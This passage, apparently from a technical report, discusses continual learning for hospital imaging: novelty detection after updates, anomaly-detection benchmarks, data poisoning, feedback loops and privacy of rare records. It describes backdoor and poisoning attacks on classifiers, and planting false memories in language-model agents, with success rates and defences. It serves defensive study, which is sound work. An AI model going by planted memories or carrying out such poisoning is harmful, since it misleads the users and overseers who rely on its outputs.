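Output scores such as softmax confidence need no stored averages, because the current model computes them for every scan. But their scale can change too. Aljundi, Olmeda Reino and colleagues (2021) found in *Continual Novelty Detection* that familiar images at first produced much larger feature values than unknown ones, but that this difference disappeared after later rounds of training. They suggest this may be one reason softmax confidence became less useful for detection.

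An update can also change what counts as unusual. The detector should flag the hospital's implant until the model has an implant class, and after that the model should label it correctly. Faber and colleagues give the example of a health monitor whose wearer takes up jogging. A high heart rate becomes normal during a run, but the monitor still has to remember what is normal for the wearer's other activities.

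The detector's accuracy tends to fall most for older classes. Aljundi and colleagues taught networks 200 classes of small photographs in ten rounds, and tested whether softmax confidence could separate known classes from classes not yet taught. With no protection against forgetting, the AUROC at the last test was 0.80 for classes from the latest round and 0.64 for earlier ones. With distillation, it was 0.77 for both. These figures include only images of known classes that the network still classified correctly, so misclassified images can't explain the gap.

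Aljundi and colleagues also studied forgotten images, which a network had once classified correctly but now got wrong. In one test, the network replayed 25 stored images per class. Using softmax confidence to separate forgotten images from images of new classes gave an error rate of about 47%, compared with 50% for guessing. An alarm after an update may therefore mean that the model has forgotten something familiar. The hospital can check by running the previous version on the same scan. If that version labels the scan correctly, engineers should add more scans of that kind to the replay data instead of creating a new class.

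### Why learning new classes requires detection

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2023) proved in *Open-World Continual Learning* that detection and learning are linked even when every input belongs to a class the model has already learned. They studied class-incremental learning, in which a model learns groups of classes, called tasks, one after another and must then choose among all the classes. In the hospital, fractures and pneumonia might form one task, and several types of implant, added in an update, might form another.

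Nobody tells the model which task a new scan belongs to, so its prediction has two parts:

p(class) = p(task) × p(class, given the task)

If the model gives the implant task a probability of 90%, and gives the correct implant 80% within that task, the correct class gets 72%. Cross-entropy turns the product into a sum:

−ln(0.72) = −ln(0.90) − ln(0.80), or 0.33 = 0.11 + 0.22

The total loss is therefore small whenever both parts are small.

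Choosing the task is a form of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Each task could have its own detector that checks only whether a scan belongs to that task. An implant would be OOD for the fracture and pneumonia detector, even though the model as a whole has learned to recognize implants. Kim and colleagues call this closed-world detection because every scan still belongs to some learned task.

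Good classification requires good detection. Suppose the model gives the correct implant a probability of 72%. The implant task's probability includes that class, so it must be at least 72%, which leaves at most 28% for all other tasks together. If each task's probability serves as its detector, every detector gives at least 72% to the right answer, whether that is "belongs here" or "doesn't". By the same reasoning, if the model gives the fracture and pneumonia task 60% on an implant scan, the correct implant can't get more than 40%, however well the model distinguishes one implant from another.

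Kim and colleagues also proved that good detectors for every task, together with good choices within each task, are enough for good classification. To cover unknown diseases, they add one more task, "none of these". If two detectors give a scan probabilities of 10% and 20%, their formula gives

p(none of these) = (0.9 × 0.8) / (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 71%

However, good closed-world detection doesn't guarantee good detection of unknown diseases, which may still look like one of the learned classes.

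The proof assumes that classes don't overlap, so it doesn't cover a scan that shows both an implant and a fracture unless the hospital makes that combination a separate class. It also applies to a model that has already been trained, so it describes what the model must achieve but not how to achieve it without forgetting.

Most importantly for the hospital, Kim and colleagues assume that labelled data is available for each new class. They point out that a system generally can't name new classes or verify its own detections without people, and that any detection error carries over into later learning. They leave for future work how a system could learn from the few labels that users could supply. The theorem therefore applies only after the hospital has found and labelled its implant scans, which may be the hardest part.

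### What 462 combinations showed

Gupta and colleagues tested how existing methods work together by pairing 15 continual learning methods with 14 detectors, for 210 combinations. They then added each of three kinds of detection training to six of the learning methods, which gave another 252. All the tests used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, which the models learned in 5, 10 or 20 groups. Photographs from classes that a model had not yet learned served as the unknown inputs.

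These are the results for softmax confidence without special training. Accuracy is the average over the stages of learning with 10 groups.

| Learning method | Accuracy | AUROC, 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all data so far | 76% | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| BiC: replay, with a correction for bias towards recent classes | 62% | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| DynamicER: replay, with a network that grows | 60% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
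| iCaRL: replay, with classification by class averages | 58% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Simple replay | 54% | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| LwF: distillation without stored images | 46% | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

Detection got worse as the number of steps increased with every method in the table except training on all the data so far, which kept it steady. This favours central retraining for a hospital that can keep its archive. The best AUROC was only 0.74, because the unknown classes came from the same collection as the known ones and looked much like them.

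Better classification did not always bring better detection. With 10 groups, DynamicER was 14 percentage points more accurate than LwF but had a lower AUROC. The best detector overall was also not always the best one for a particular learning method. Mahalanobis distance was among the weakest detectors overall, yet it did 12% better with iCaRL than with training on all the data. Both iCaRL and Mahalanobis distance rely on class averages, so iCaRL may keep the features in a form that suits a distance-based detector.

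Simple output scores, including softmax confidence and energy, were the most reliable across learning methods, well ahead of Mahalanobis distance and OpenMax. Those two rely on stored statistics, and after each stage Gupta and colleagues added statistics for the new classes without recomputing those for the old ones. The outdated averages may explain much of the poor result. A hospital with an archive can avoid this problem by passing its old scans through the new model and recomputing every average.

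Training specifically for detection helped some learning methods and badly hurt others. With 10 groups, outlier exposure raised the AUROC of simple replay from 0.65 to 0.72 with almost no loss of accuracy, but it cut iCaRL's accuracy from 58% to 25% and also made its detection worse. PixMix, which mixes fractal patterns into the training images, improved detection for all six learning methods with 10 groups, and only one lost accuracy. Engineers therefore have to test the learning method and the detector together.

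The benchmark's images measure 32 by 32 pixels, while a scan of 1,000 by 1,000 has nearly a thousand times as many pixels. The network was small, and each new class came with 500 training images, whereas a rare event might provide only five. The benchmark is useful for deciding which combinations to try first, but its AUROC values don't predict how well a detector would work on hospital scans.

### Detection without stored scans

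A hospital that must delete patient records can't recompute averages for its old classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (Udayangani, Salim and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such cases. The method freezes a large pretrained network and trains only a classifier on top of it and, for each group of classes, a small set of prompts and matching keys.

Freezing the network keeps its features from changing, but doesn't always remove the bias against older classes. Udayangani and colleagues started with a classifier already known for resisting forgetting, but the classifier still confused unknown images with older classes far more often than with recent ones. The trained layer on top of a frozen network can therefore cause the same problem as changing features.

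That classifier passes each feature value z through a row of bell curves:

response = exp(−(z − centre)² / (2 × width²))

A narrow curve responds only to values close to its centre, which makes it easier to tell a known class from something similar. Udayangani and colleagues use narrow curves for old groups and wider ones for recent groups. With five groups, for example, the widths can rise in equal steps from 0.5 to 1 times the standard width. For each new image, the system picks the group with the most similar key and uses that group's width. It then multiplies softmax confidence by the similarity, so an image scores high only if it matches both a known class and a known group.

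On photographs of 200 bird species, the average AUROC rose from 0.82 with equal widths to 0.84 with the full method, while accuracy stayed at 78%. An ordinary linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.79 and an accuracy of 68%. On ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as sketches, cartoons and graffiti, the AUROC rose by only 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and accuracy fell slightly. Udayangani and colleagues explain that narrow curves work less well when members of a class vary a lot. In the hospital, narrow curves might help separate a new disease from pneumonia but make it harder to recognize pneumonia on a new scanner.

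The formula for the widths also requires the total number of groups in advance, which the hospital doesn't know. A simpler option is to replace the stored average with the classifier's weights for each class, because those weights change along with the features. When Aljundi and colleagues tried this, the better of their two scores had an average AUROC one to two percentage points higher than softmax confidence in most tests.

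### Detectors that learn what is normal

In a factory, the detector is often the whole model. It learns what normal products look like from images of them alone, and it has to learn again when the product changes. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (Weatherly and Lin, 2026) compared such detectors in two settings. In one, the detectors learned 15 kinds of product and surface, one after another. In the other, they inspected magnetic tiles while the images changed over ten steps in colour, sharpness or geometry.

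The table gives the AUROC after the last step. UCAD was the best overall of three methods designed for continual anomaly detection.

| Method | 15 product types | Colour drift | Blur | Geometric drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSaur: frozen network, separate memories | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| PatchCore with replay | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.51 |
| UCAD | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| EfficientAD with replay | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

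Weatherly and Lin's own method, DINOSaur, divides each image into patches, converts them into features with a frozen network and stores a selection of the features from normal images. For a new image, it measures the distance from each patch's features to the closest stored features from around the same position. The largest of these distances is the anomaly score. DINOSaur keeps a separate memory of stored features for each product type and uses the memory whose average image features are closest to those of the new image. Learning a new product type adds a memory without changing the old ones, so DINOSaur showed no forgetting on the product types.

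PatchCore also leaves its feature network unchanged. Replay alone doesn't explain its good results, because EfficientAD also used replay and performed close to chance. The comparison is a harder test for the dedicated methods, since Weatherly and Lin note that earlier tests of two of them used artificial anomalies in training.

A frozen network doesn't protect against every kind of change. When the tiles shifted, rotated or changed shape in the image, every method dropped to doing about as well as guessing. Each detector also received a new set of normal images at every step of the test. In a real factory, somebody would first have to notice the drift and collect those images.

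Even a detector that ranks images well can have a badly set threshold. Weatherly and Lin set theirs at the 97.5th percentile of the training scores, which would suggest a false alarm rate of 2.5%. But DINOSaur's accuracy of 83% and detection rate of 99% on the product types imply that nearly 60% of normal test images raised an alarm. One likely reason is that the memory contained patches from the training images, which made those images look unusually normal. Engineers should therefore set thresholds using images that the detector has never stored.

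Network security raises a similar problem, because normal traffic changes when a company adds servers or services. Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo (2026), in *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection*, built five test sequences from records of normal traffic and attacks. These are the AUROC values for a variational autoencoder, a detector based on reconstruction error:

| Training | One dataset, 6 tasks | Three datasets, 13 tasks |
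|---|---|---|
| Latest task only | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Latest task plus replay | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| All data so far | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Separate detector for each task | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Training on all the data did worse than replay here, although it gave the best results in the table from Gupta and colleagues. Faber and colleagues attribute the worse result to very unequal task sizes, whereas the classes in CIFAR-100 are all the same size. A hospital that retrains on its whole archive should therefore give enough weight to scans from a rarely used portable scanner, or ordinary scans from that machine may look abnormal.

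The separate detectors did best partly because the test always used the right one for each task. In practice, the system would have to choose the detector itself, which is the task-choice problem that Kim and colleagues analysed. DINOSaur's method for choosing a memory is one possible solution, but it would be harder to apply when types of traffic overlap.

The results probably overstate how much a detector would forget on ordinary traffic. To make the benchmark demanding, Faber and colleagues removed tasks that detectors trained on other tasks could easily handle. Attacks also made up 10% to 28% of the test data, so the AUROC values are weak evidence about precision when attacks are rare.

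### How an anomaly becomes normal by accident

Both benchmarks supply clean normal data for training, but a detector that learns from a live stream doesn't have such data. It usually assumes that everything is normal unless it raised an alarm that a reviewer didn't dismiss. If it misses an anomaly, the next update can teach it that such cases are normal, making it more likely to miss the next one.

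Suppose the hospital's detector catches 90 of the 100 dangerous findings a year, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 30% of those. If the hospital then adds every unconfirmed scan to its normal data, it will add 37 dangerous findings a year, 10 that the detector missed and 27 that reviewers dismissed. They make up a tiny share of a million scans, but their effect depends on the detector.

A detector that compares each scan only with its nearest neighbour in memory can start missing a disease after one mistake. If it wrongly stores a scan of an unknown disease as normal, a near-identical scan will have a distance close to zero and raise no alarm. Averaging the distance over more neighbours gives some protection. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the average is above 8, and a scan of the disease lies 10 away from every ordinary scan but only 1 away from another scan of the same disease. With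 five neighbours, one wrongly stored scan lowers the average to 8.2, which still raises an alarm. Two lower it to 6.4, so the detector treats the new scan as normal.

The way a detector selects its memory can make this worse. DINOSaur repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those already selected, so a small memory covers as much of the normal variation as possible. If the data included an anomaly, this rule would select its patches among the first. Weatherly and Lin's training images were all normal, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

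Autoencoders and detectors based on averages are less sensitive to a single case, but they can come to treat an anomaly as normal if it develops slowly. Suppose a worn part in a scanner raises image noise by half a standard deviation each week, and an alarm sounds when the weekly average is more than three standard deviations above a reference level. If engineers reset the reference every week to the previous week's average, the alarm never sounds, even after the noise has risen by five standard deviations in ten weeks. With a fixed reference, the alarm sounds in the seventh week.

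The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed reference detector alongside the updated one. If only the fixed detector flags a scan, a person should decide whether what counts as normal has changed. The hospital can also wait several months before using new scans to update the detector, so that later diagnoses can reveal some of the misses. This delay makes the detector slower to adapt to a new scanner, but radiologists can confirm a separate set of scans from that machine in the meantime.

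A random check is unlikely to find the contamination, since a random sample of 10,000 scans would contain about 0.4 of the 37 absorbed findings on average. Checking the most unusual scans before they enter the memory makes more sense, although this won't catch findings that look normal to the detector. An attacker can also cause the same absorption deliberately by supplying the examples.

### What to do after each update

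Before an update, the hospital should save the old model together with its detector, stored averages and thresholds. It can then compare the old and new versions on the same scans, and restore the full saved set if the update fails.

After the update, engineers first pass the archived training scans through the new model to recompute the class averages, covariance matrices and stored neighbours for both old and new classes. They can skip this step if the detector has its own frozen network and only the classifier has changed, but they still need to give the detector examples of anything that has become normal. The hospital should also keep using an output score from the classifier, because a separate detector can't reveal when the classifier has forgotten a disease.

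Next, engineers reset the alarm thresholds with recent, confirmed-normal scans that neither the model nor the detector has used. For a false alarm rate of 0.009%, they need about 25,600 scans, as calculated earlier, or a little over nine days of the hospital's scans. They should also check false alarms separately for each scanner and for older and newer classes, because one portable machine can produce many false alarms even when the overall rate is acceptable.

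If the classifier for the dangerous finding has changed, its probabilities and alarm threshold need recalibration too. Recalibration requires labelled cases of the finding as well as ordinary scans, and the probabilities must be adjusted to the finding's real base rate.

Engineers then hold the thresholds fixed and retest the detector on old anomalies that they have kept out of training and calibration. The correct result for some of these anomalies will have changed.

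| Stored cases | Expected result after the update |
|---|---|
| Implants that now have a class | Correct label, with no alarm for an unknown kind |
| Kinds that still have no class | Alarm for an unknown kind |
| The dangerous finding, including cases the old version missed | Alarm from the classifier trained on that finding |
| Truncated or wrongly filed scans | Rejection by the file checks or an alarm |
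| Anomalies once stored as normal by mistake | Alarm, after engineers have removed them from the normal data |
| Ordinary scans from seasonal or rarely used equipment | No alarm |

Engineers should compare the old and new detectors' results case by case as well as in total. If the old detector caught 54 of 60 anomalies and the new one catches 51, the new one may miss eight that the old one caught and catch five that the old one missed. Those eight could all show the same disease. Even if the new detector catches all 60, its miss rate for similar cases could be as high as 5% at the 95% confidence level.

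If the detector misses a group of old anomalies in the retest, engineers should check for outdated averages, classes the model has forgotten, and anomalies mixed into the normal data before they lower the threshold. If they use stored cases to choose a threshold, they need different cases to test it.

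## Preventing poisoned data, feedback loops and exposure of rare records

In data poisoning, someone places examples in the training data to make the trained model misbehave. Accidental labelling errors can do similar damage, but an attacker can choose the examples that do the most harm. Common defences against poisoning discard examples that look unlike the rest, which are the ones the hospital most wants its model to learn from.

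### Why poison and rare examples look alike

Some poisoning attacks lower a model's overall accuracy, while others cause errors on inputs the attacker chooses. A backdoor attack causes errors only when an input carries a hidden pattern, called a trigger. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that a deep network can memorise poisoned examples without getting noticeably worse at anything else. Good average accuracy therefore doesn't show that the training data were clean.

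A simple weighted average shows why rare examples raise the stakes. The influence of one example is

share of one example = its weight / sum of all weights

Suppose a training set has 10,000 scans, ten of which are labelled as showing a rare finding, and one of those ten is false. With equal weights, the false scan carries 0.01% of the total weight. If engineers weight each of the ten 999 times as heavily as each other scan, so that the rare finding counts as much as everything else together, the false scan's share rises to 5%. An error of 100 in its value would then shift the weighted average by 5 instead of 0.01.

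In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in neural networks that classify images, although these don't compute a simple average. They tested Just Train Twice (JTT), a method that helps a model learn rare groups without knowing which examples belong to them. JTT trains one model, finds the training images it gets wrong, and gives those images more weight when training a second model. They also tested EPIc, a defence that removes isolated examples during training. The table gives results for a backdoor attack on photographs of faces, where the rare group was blond men and 1% of the training images were poisoned.

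| Method | Attack success | Accuracy on the worst-served group | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, prevented from giving poison more weight | 0.3% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| JTT as designed | 97.7% | 79.3% | 82.6% |
| EPIc, prevented from removing rare images | 0.3% | 54.8% | 93.9% |
| EPIc as designed | 0.1% | 40.5% | 94.0% |

JTT selected nearly all the poisoned images along with the rare ones, and the attack went from almost never working to almost always working. EPIc blocked the attack but also removed most of the rare images, which lowered accuracy on the worst-served group by 14 percentage points while hardly changing overall accuracy. Removing the rare images added almost no protection, since the attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time when EPIc kept them. But EPIc could keep them only because the researchers specified which images were rare. Using JTT and EPIc together didn't solve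 the problem either.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, a defender can't use a model's loss to pick out rare examples without also picking out poison. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 95% on ordinary scans and 30% on rare ones. If an attacker reverses the label of an ordinary scan, the model gives the false label a probability of only 5%. The loss is then 3.0 on the mislabeled scan and 1.2 on the rare one, so any rule that gives more weight to high-loss scans will give the mislabeled scan more weight than the rare one. The proof covers two classes and reversed labels, and requires the probabilities within each group to vary little. In theory, a defender could use the same result to remove poison by discarding the highest-loss examples first, but in the experiments EPIc removed poison and rare images at similar rates.

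Filtering can still be worthwhile where rare cases don't matter much. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports that removing the most unusual 10% of a large collection of web images cut the success rate of most attacks to below 1%, with little effect on average performance. At the hospital, such a filter would remove 100,000 scans a year, which could include all 100 dangerous findings, and overall accuracy would hardly change.

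Filtering is more precise when it starts from examples that someone has verified. *SAGE* (2026) describes one such method, which found more than 480 of 500 poisoned images while removing between about 770 and 1,000 images in total. EPIc removed more than 9,000 in the same comparison. Between 35% and 51% of the images that the newer method removed were clean, which is too many to lose if they are the rare ones. But an expert could check 1,000 images in about 17 hours at one minute each, so the hospital could use such a filter to choose scans for review instead of deleting them.

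### How one bad update affects the others

When a model learns in sequence, a poisoned update can damage both what it learned before and what it learns afterwards. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who could alter the data for only one task and couldn't see the model or any other task. The attacker left the labels correct but applied ordinary image distortions to some of the pictures. The models learned ten classes of small photographs in five tasks, and the third task was poisoned. The sequential learner used distillation and stored no old images.

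| Training | Final accuracy on earlier tasks | On later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks together, clean | 93.4% | 92.4% |
| All tasks together, one poisoned | 93.8% | 92.7% |
| One task at a time, clean | 62.3% | 63.9% |
| One task at a time, one poisoned | 43.8% | 50.2% |

Training on all the data together confined the damage to the poisoned classes, because clean examples of the other classes were always present. This is another advantage of central retraining on a full archive. Pawlak and colleagues found that storing some clean examples also reduced the damage in sequential learning.

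Accuracy on held-out data from the poisoned task still looked reasonable because those data were poisoned too. A hospital that tests an update only on scans from the same supplier could miss poisoning for the same reason. The attack needed to affect a large part of the task's data to work well, so mixing sources within each update should make such an attack harder.

Their defence saves the model before each task, checks afterwards whether its internal responses have changed unusually, and restores the saved version if they have. In a test where 8% of tasks were poisoned, it caught 80% of one type of attack and 60% of another. The published accuracy figures imply that about half of its alarms were true for the first type and three in ten for the second. If 1% of updates were poisoned, about one alarm in nine would be true, even for the first type. Each false alarm discards a legitimate update,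 and updates that teach the model something new may be especially likely to raise an alarm. Setting the method's threshold also requires an early task known to be clean.

An attacker who can return repeatedly is harder to defend against. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied when a model trained with a penalty on weight changes will still approach the correct solution as updates accumulate.

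| Attacks | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| On a fixed share of updates, with errors that lean in one direction | None |
| On a fixed share of updates, with random noise of unlimited size | None |
| On a fixed number of updates, with errors of any size | Approaches the correct solution if each update is checked |
| On a fixed share of updates, with limited noise that doesn't lean in any direction | Approaches the correct solution |

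The first result matters most to the hospital. Repeated attacks that push the data in one direction can look statistically the same as legitimate drift, so a model that rejects the attacks also rejects the drift. The hospital needs information from outside the data stream to tell them apart.

Hu and Duan's defence against a fixed number of attacks compares each update with the one before. If the pair looks abnormal, the defence discards both updates because it can't tell which was poisoned. The error caused by K attacks in T updates is then proportional to K²/T. Twice as many attacks therefore require four times as many updates to reach the same error, and a service that updates weekly makes only 52 a year. In their experiments, the defence detected every attack when 10 of 100 tasks were poisoned. But the proof assumes that the model is linear, that attackers falsify only labels, and that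 the correct relation between inputs and answers never changes. The last assumption would fail if clinicians revised their criteria for the dangerous finding.

Replay buffers can help or harm, depending on whether the stored examples were clean to begin with. Hu and Duan found that replay resisted occasional attacks better than a penalty on weight changes, because the stored clean examples limited how far the model shifted. Under frequent attacks, replay did worse. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that a single corruption in a buffer carries forward, because every later update relies on what is stored there. *METANOIA* (2025), which presents an intrusion detector that analyses computers' system logs and keeps learning, likewise acknowledges that replay makes the system more sensitive to poisoning. If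 a false scan entered the small buffer described earlier, the model could replay it about 500 times a year.

Collecting unusual inputs for retraining can bring in poisoned data. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied a malware detector that retrains on the recent files that differ most from its training data. Some of those files come from shared platforms where anyone can upload. Analysts may label each file correctly and still overlook an attacker's small change to it. A hospital that collects its most unusual scans from outside partners would face the same risk.

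### Gradual changes to what counts as normal

A detector that updates its model of normal inputs can accidentally learn to accept an anomaly, and an attacker can cause this deliberately. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much effort this takes against a simple detector that stores the average of past inputs and accepts anything within a fixed radius of that average. The attacker sends inputs that the detector accepts but that slowly move the average towards something it should reject.

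A detector is harder to poison if it keeps every input instead of only a fixed number of recent ones. Suppose it starts with 10,000 inputs and the attacker wants to move the average by three radii. The attacker needs at least 191,000 inputs if the detector keeps them all, because each new one counts for less, but only 30,000 if it keeps a fixed number. However, a detector that keeps every input also adapts very slowly to a new scanner.

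Limiting the attacker's share of the data works better. If the attacker supplies a share v of the inputs, the expected shift can never exceed

v / (1 − v) radii

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can shift the detector's average by at most 0.11 radii, however long the attack lasts. At 50%, the limit is one full radius. These limits depend on the attacker's total share, so capping each account at 10% offers little protection against someone with five accounts. The result applies only to detectors that use a single average, not to those that compare each input with its nearest neighbours.

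Central retraining doesn't remove this risk, because somebody still has to decide which data are normal, and the data that engineers collect for offline training can also be contaminated. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that studies of self-updating detectors don't fully cover this kind of contamination.

### Contaminated agent memories

Language-model agents that keep notes can store false information in one session and act on it much later. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,227 cases and ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Without false memories, the agents answered about 94% of the test questions correctly. The table shows how often they gave the attacker's intended answer after a false memory was planted.

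| Defence | All cases | Harm in a single note | Harm only when notes combine | Harm only in a certain situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Consistency check before storage | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Combined defences | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

Checking a note before storing it works well when the note is harmful on its own, but less well when each note looks reasonable and the harm appears only later, when the agent reads several together or meets a particular situation. Filtering out unusual notes helped least, and it could discard a true lesson from a rare case. The agents' accuracy on clean tasks hardly fell with that filter, but those tasks weren't designed to test whether unusual true lessons survived.

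When Gao and colleagues removed the notes that had corrupted answers, between 89% and 96% of those answers became correct. In practice, finding these notes is much easier if each note records its source. The source is also a useful warning sign, because notes from tools and other agents did more damage than notes from users. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and Minnich, 2026) reports that all five memory systems tested were vulnerable, though the effects varied a lot between them.

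### When a model's decisions change its labels

A model can also corrupt its own training data without an attacker. In a feedback loop, its decisions affect the data its next version learns from.

Suppose a hospital has a second model that warns of sepsis, and 1,000 patients a year show a certain pattern of test results. Without a warning, 300 of them would develop sepsis. The model warns about all 1,000, and early treatment prevents 200 of the cases. The records now show sepsis in only 10% of patients with this pattern, although the risk without early treatment is 30%. If the model warns only when the predicted risk is at least 20%, and engineers retrain it on these records, the new version will stop warning about the pattern. Cases will return to 300 a year, and a later retraining will bring the warning back.

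The first remedy is to record whether staff saw a warning and what they did next. Engineers can then estimate what would have happened without treatment, but only if some similar patients went untreated. Counting every treated patient as a case of sepsis creates the opposite error, because any warning that leads to treatment then counts as correct. Records from before the model was introduced aren't affected by its warnings, but they become less useful as patients and equipment change.

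Hiding warnings from a random group of patients would give labels that the warnings haven't affected, but it is unacceptable once the hospital has good reason to think that the warnings prevent harm. It should therefore be done before anyone relies on the model. The developers of the intensive-care model described earlier hid its alerts from clinicians during their trial, so the alerts couldn't affect the outcomes. If a hospital can't introduce a warning system on every ward at once, it can choose the order at random and compare the wards that have the system with those still waiting for it.

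When a fraud model blocks a payment, the bank usually doesn't find out whether the payment was fraudulent, so it has no label to train on. Suppose the bank blocks 5,000 payments a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Labeling them all as fraud would add 4,000 wrong labels to the next model's training data, but leaving them out would remove the payments that looked most suspicious.

The bank can let through a random 1% of the payments it would otherwise block, or 50 a month. On average, 10 of the 50 will be fraudulent. That result would suggest that about 20% of all blocked payments are fraudulent, though with such a small sample the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 34%. In training, the bank gives each of the 50 a weight of 100, because it represents 100 blocked payments. If the average fraud costs €100, the bank loses about €1,000 a month, which is cheap if the experiment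 helps it stop blocking thousands of honest customers.

The method is much weaker for rare kinds of fraud. If 20 of the 5,000 blocked payments belong to a new scheme, the sample has only an 18% chance of containing any of them. The bank can limit the losses by letting only small payments through, but then it learns nothing about large ones. Because of the high weights, one wrong label also counts a hundred times.

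Random exceptions are reasonable when the loss is small, reversible and borne by the organisation running the experiment. A bank, for example, can refund a customer who loses money. A hospital must not ignore a random sample of alarms for a dangerous finding, and a car must not ignore a random sample of hazards, but both can make exceptions in the safer direction. The hospital can give an extra review to a random sample of scans that raised no alarm, which takes time but doesn't reduce anyone's care.

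### Why rare records are easier to expose

A model can reveal information about the people in its training data, and patients with rare conditions face the greatest risk. Vitaly Feldman gave a reason in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Many real datasets have a long tail of kinds of example that each appear once or twice. A model can't learn a general pattern from a single example, so it has to memorise that example to recognise the next one of its kind. Training also can't distinguish single examples whose kind will appear again from errors, so the most accurate model may have to memorise them all.

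The hospital's archive has 50 kinds seen once and 20 seen twice. The Good–Turing method estimates that the kinds seen once will account for about 40 (2 × 20) of the next million scans. A model that did not memorise single examples could get most of those 40 wrong.

Researchers measure memorisation by training many models with and without a given example:

memorisation = share of models right on the example when trained with it − share right when trained without it

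A scan's memorisation score measures how much training on that scan improves models' chances of recognising it. If 95% of models recognise an implant scan after training on it and 20% recognise it without that training, its score is 75 percentage points. A common scan might score close to zero, because models can learn the same thing from other scans. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang used this measure in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) and found that strongly memorised images were often unusual or wrongly labelled. Removing these images reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random images.

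The same gap creates a privacy risk. Someone who has a patient's scan and can query the model may be able to tell from its confidence whether the scan was in the training data. If the training set contains only patients with a certain disease, that reveals the patient's diagnosis. Removing names from the scans doesn't prevent this. Some models that generate text or images can also reproduce parts of their training data.

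Giving rare examples more weight probably increases the risk of exposing them, because it resembles repeating them. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that language models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. This is a reason to be careful about replaying the same few patients' scans hundreds of times, although we can't infer from it how large the effect would be in a scan classifier.

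Deleting the most exposed records doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues removed the examples most vulnerable to a privacy attack, and other examples that had been safe became vulnerable because they now stood out as the rarest remaining cases.

### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. In its simplest form, it requires that for every possible result

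probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of recognising an implant without having trained on the only scan that shows it. With ε at 0.5, training on the scan can raise this chance to at most 33%. The allowed change compounds with each additional scan, so training on five scans of the implant could raise the chance to as much as 93%. Strong privacy therefore prevents a model from learning much from a single case, whatever the training method, but barely limits what it can learn from thousands of similar scans.

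With a larger ε, such as 8, this formal limit no longer matters much, but the usual training method still tends to reduce accuracy more on rare cases than on common ones. It caps the length of each example's gradient, adds up the gradients, and adds random noise. If the cap is 1, an ordinary scan with a gradient of length 0.5 keeps all of its effect. A rare scan that the model gets badly wrong might have a gradient of length 20 and would lose 95% of its effect. If engineers have given the rare scan extra weight, capping its gradient removes that extra weight too.

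The noise is then the same size whether a lesson comes from many scans or only one. If 200 ordinary scans each push the weights by 0.5 in the same direction, their total of 100 easily exceeds noise of 5, but the rare scan's push of 1 is too small to stand out from that noise. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that accuracy fell more for under-represented groups.

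The same limits also reduce the influence of a false example. Privacy and resistance to poisoning therefore both conflict with learning from single cases, and the hospital has to choose how much a model may learn from one patient. For the dangerous finding, it could train without strong differential privacy but restrict who can query the model and show users only the finding, not detailed probabilities. This makes attacks harder but gives no mathematical guarantee of privacy. For a kind of finding seen only once, it may be better to leave the scan out of training and send similar scans to a radiologist.

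### Safeguards from collection to rollback

The first safeguard is provenance, a record of where each example came from and what happened to it. For each scan, the hospital should record the source, the scanner, who labelled it, why it was collected (an alarm, a complaint or a random check), and whether staff saw a warning. It should also store a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes to the file. The hospital needs these records to find the other scans from a source that turns out to be bad. They don't prove that a scan is genuine, however, since a trusted partner can make mistakes or be hacked.

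Next, engineers quarantine new and unusual scans. A radiologist still reads each scan and treats the patient as usual, but engineers keep the scan out of the training set, the replay buffer and the detector's normal data. This partly resolves the conflict with outlier filters, because a filter can send a scan to quarantine instead of deleting the only example of a new disease. Quarantine delays training on these scans, and the model will keep making the same mistake in the meantime.

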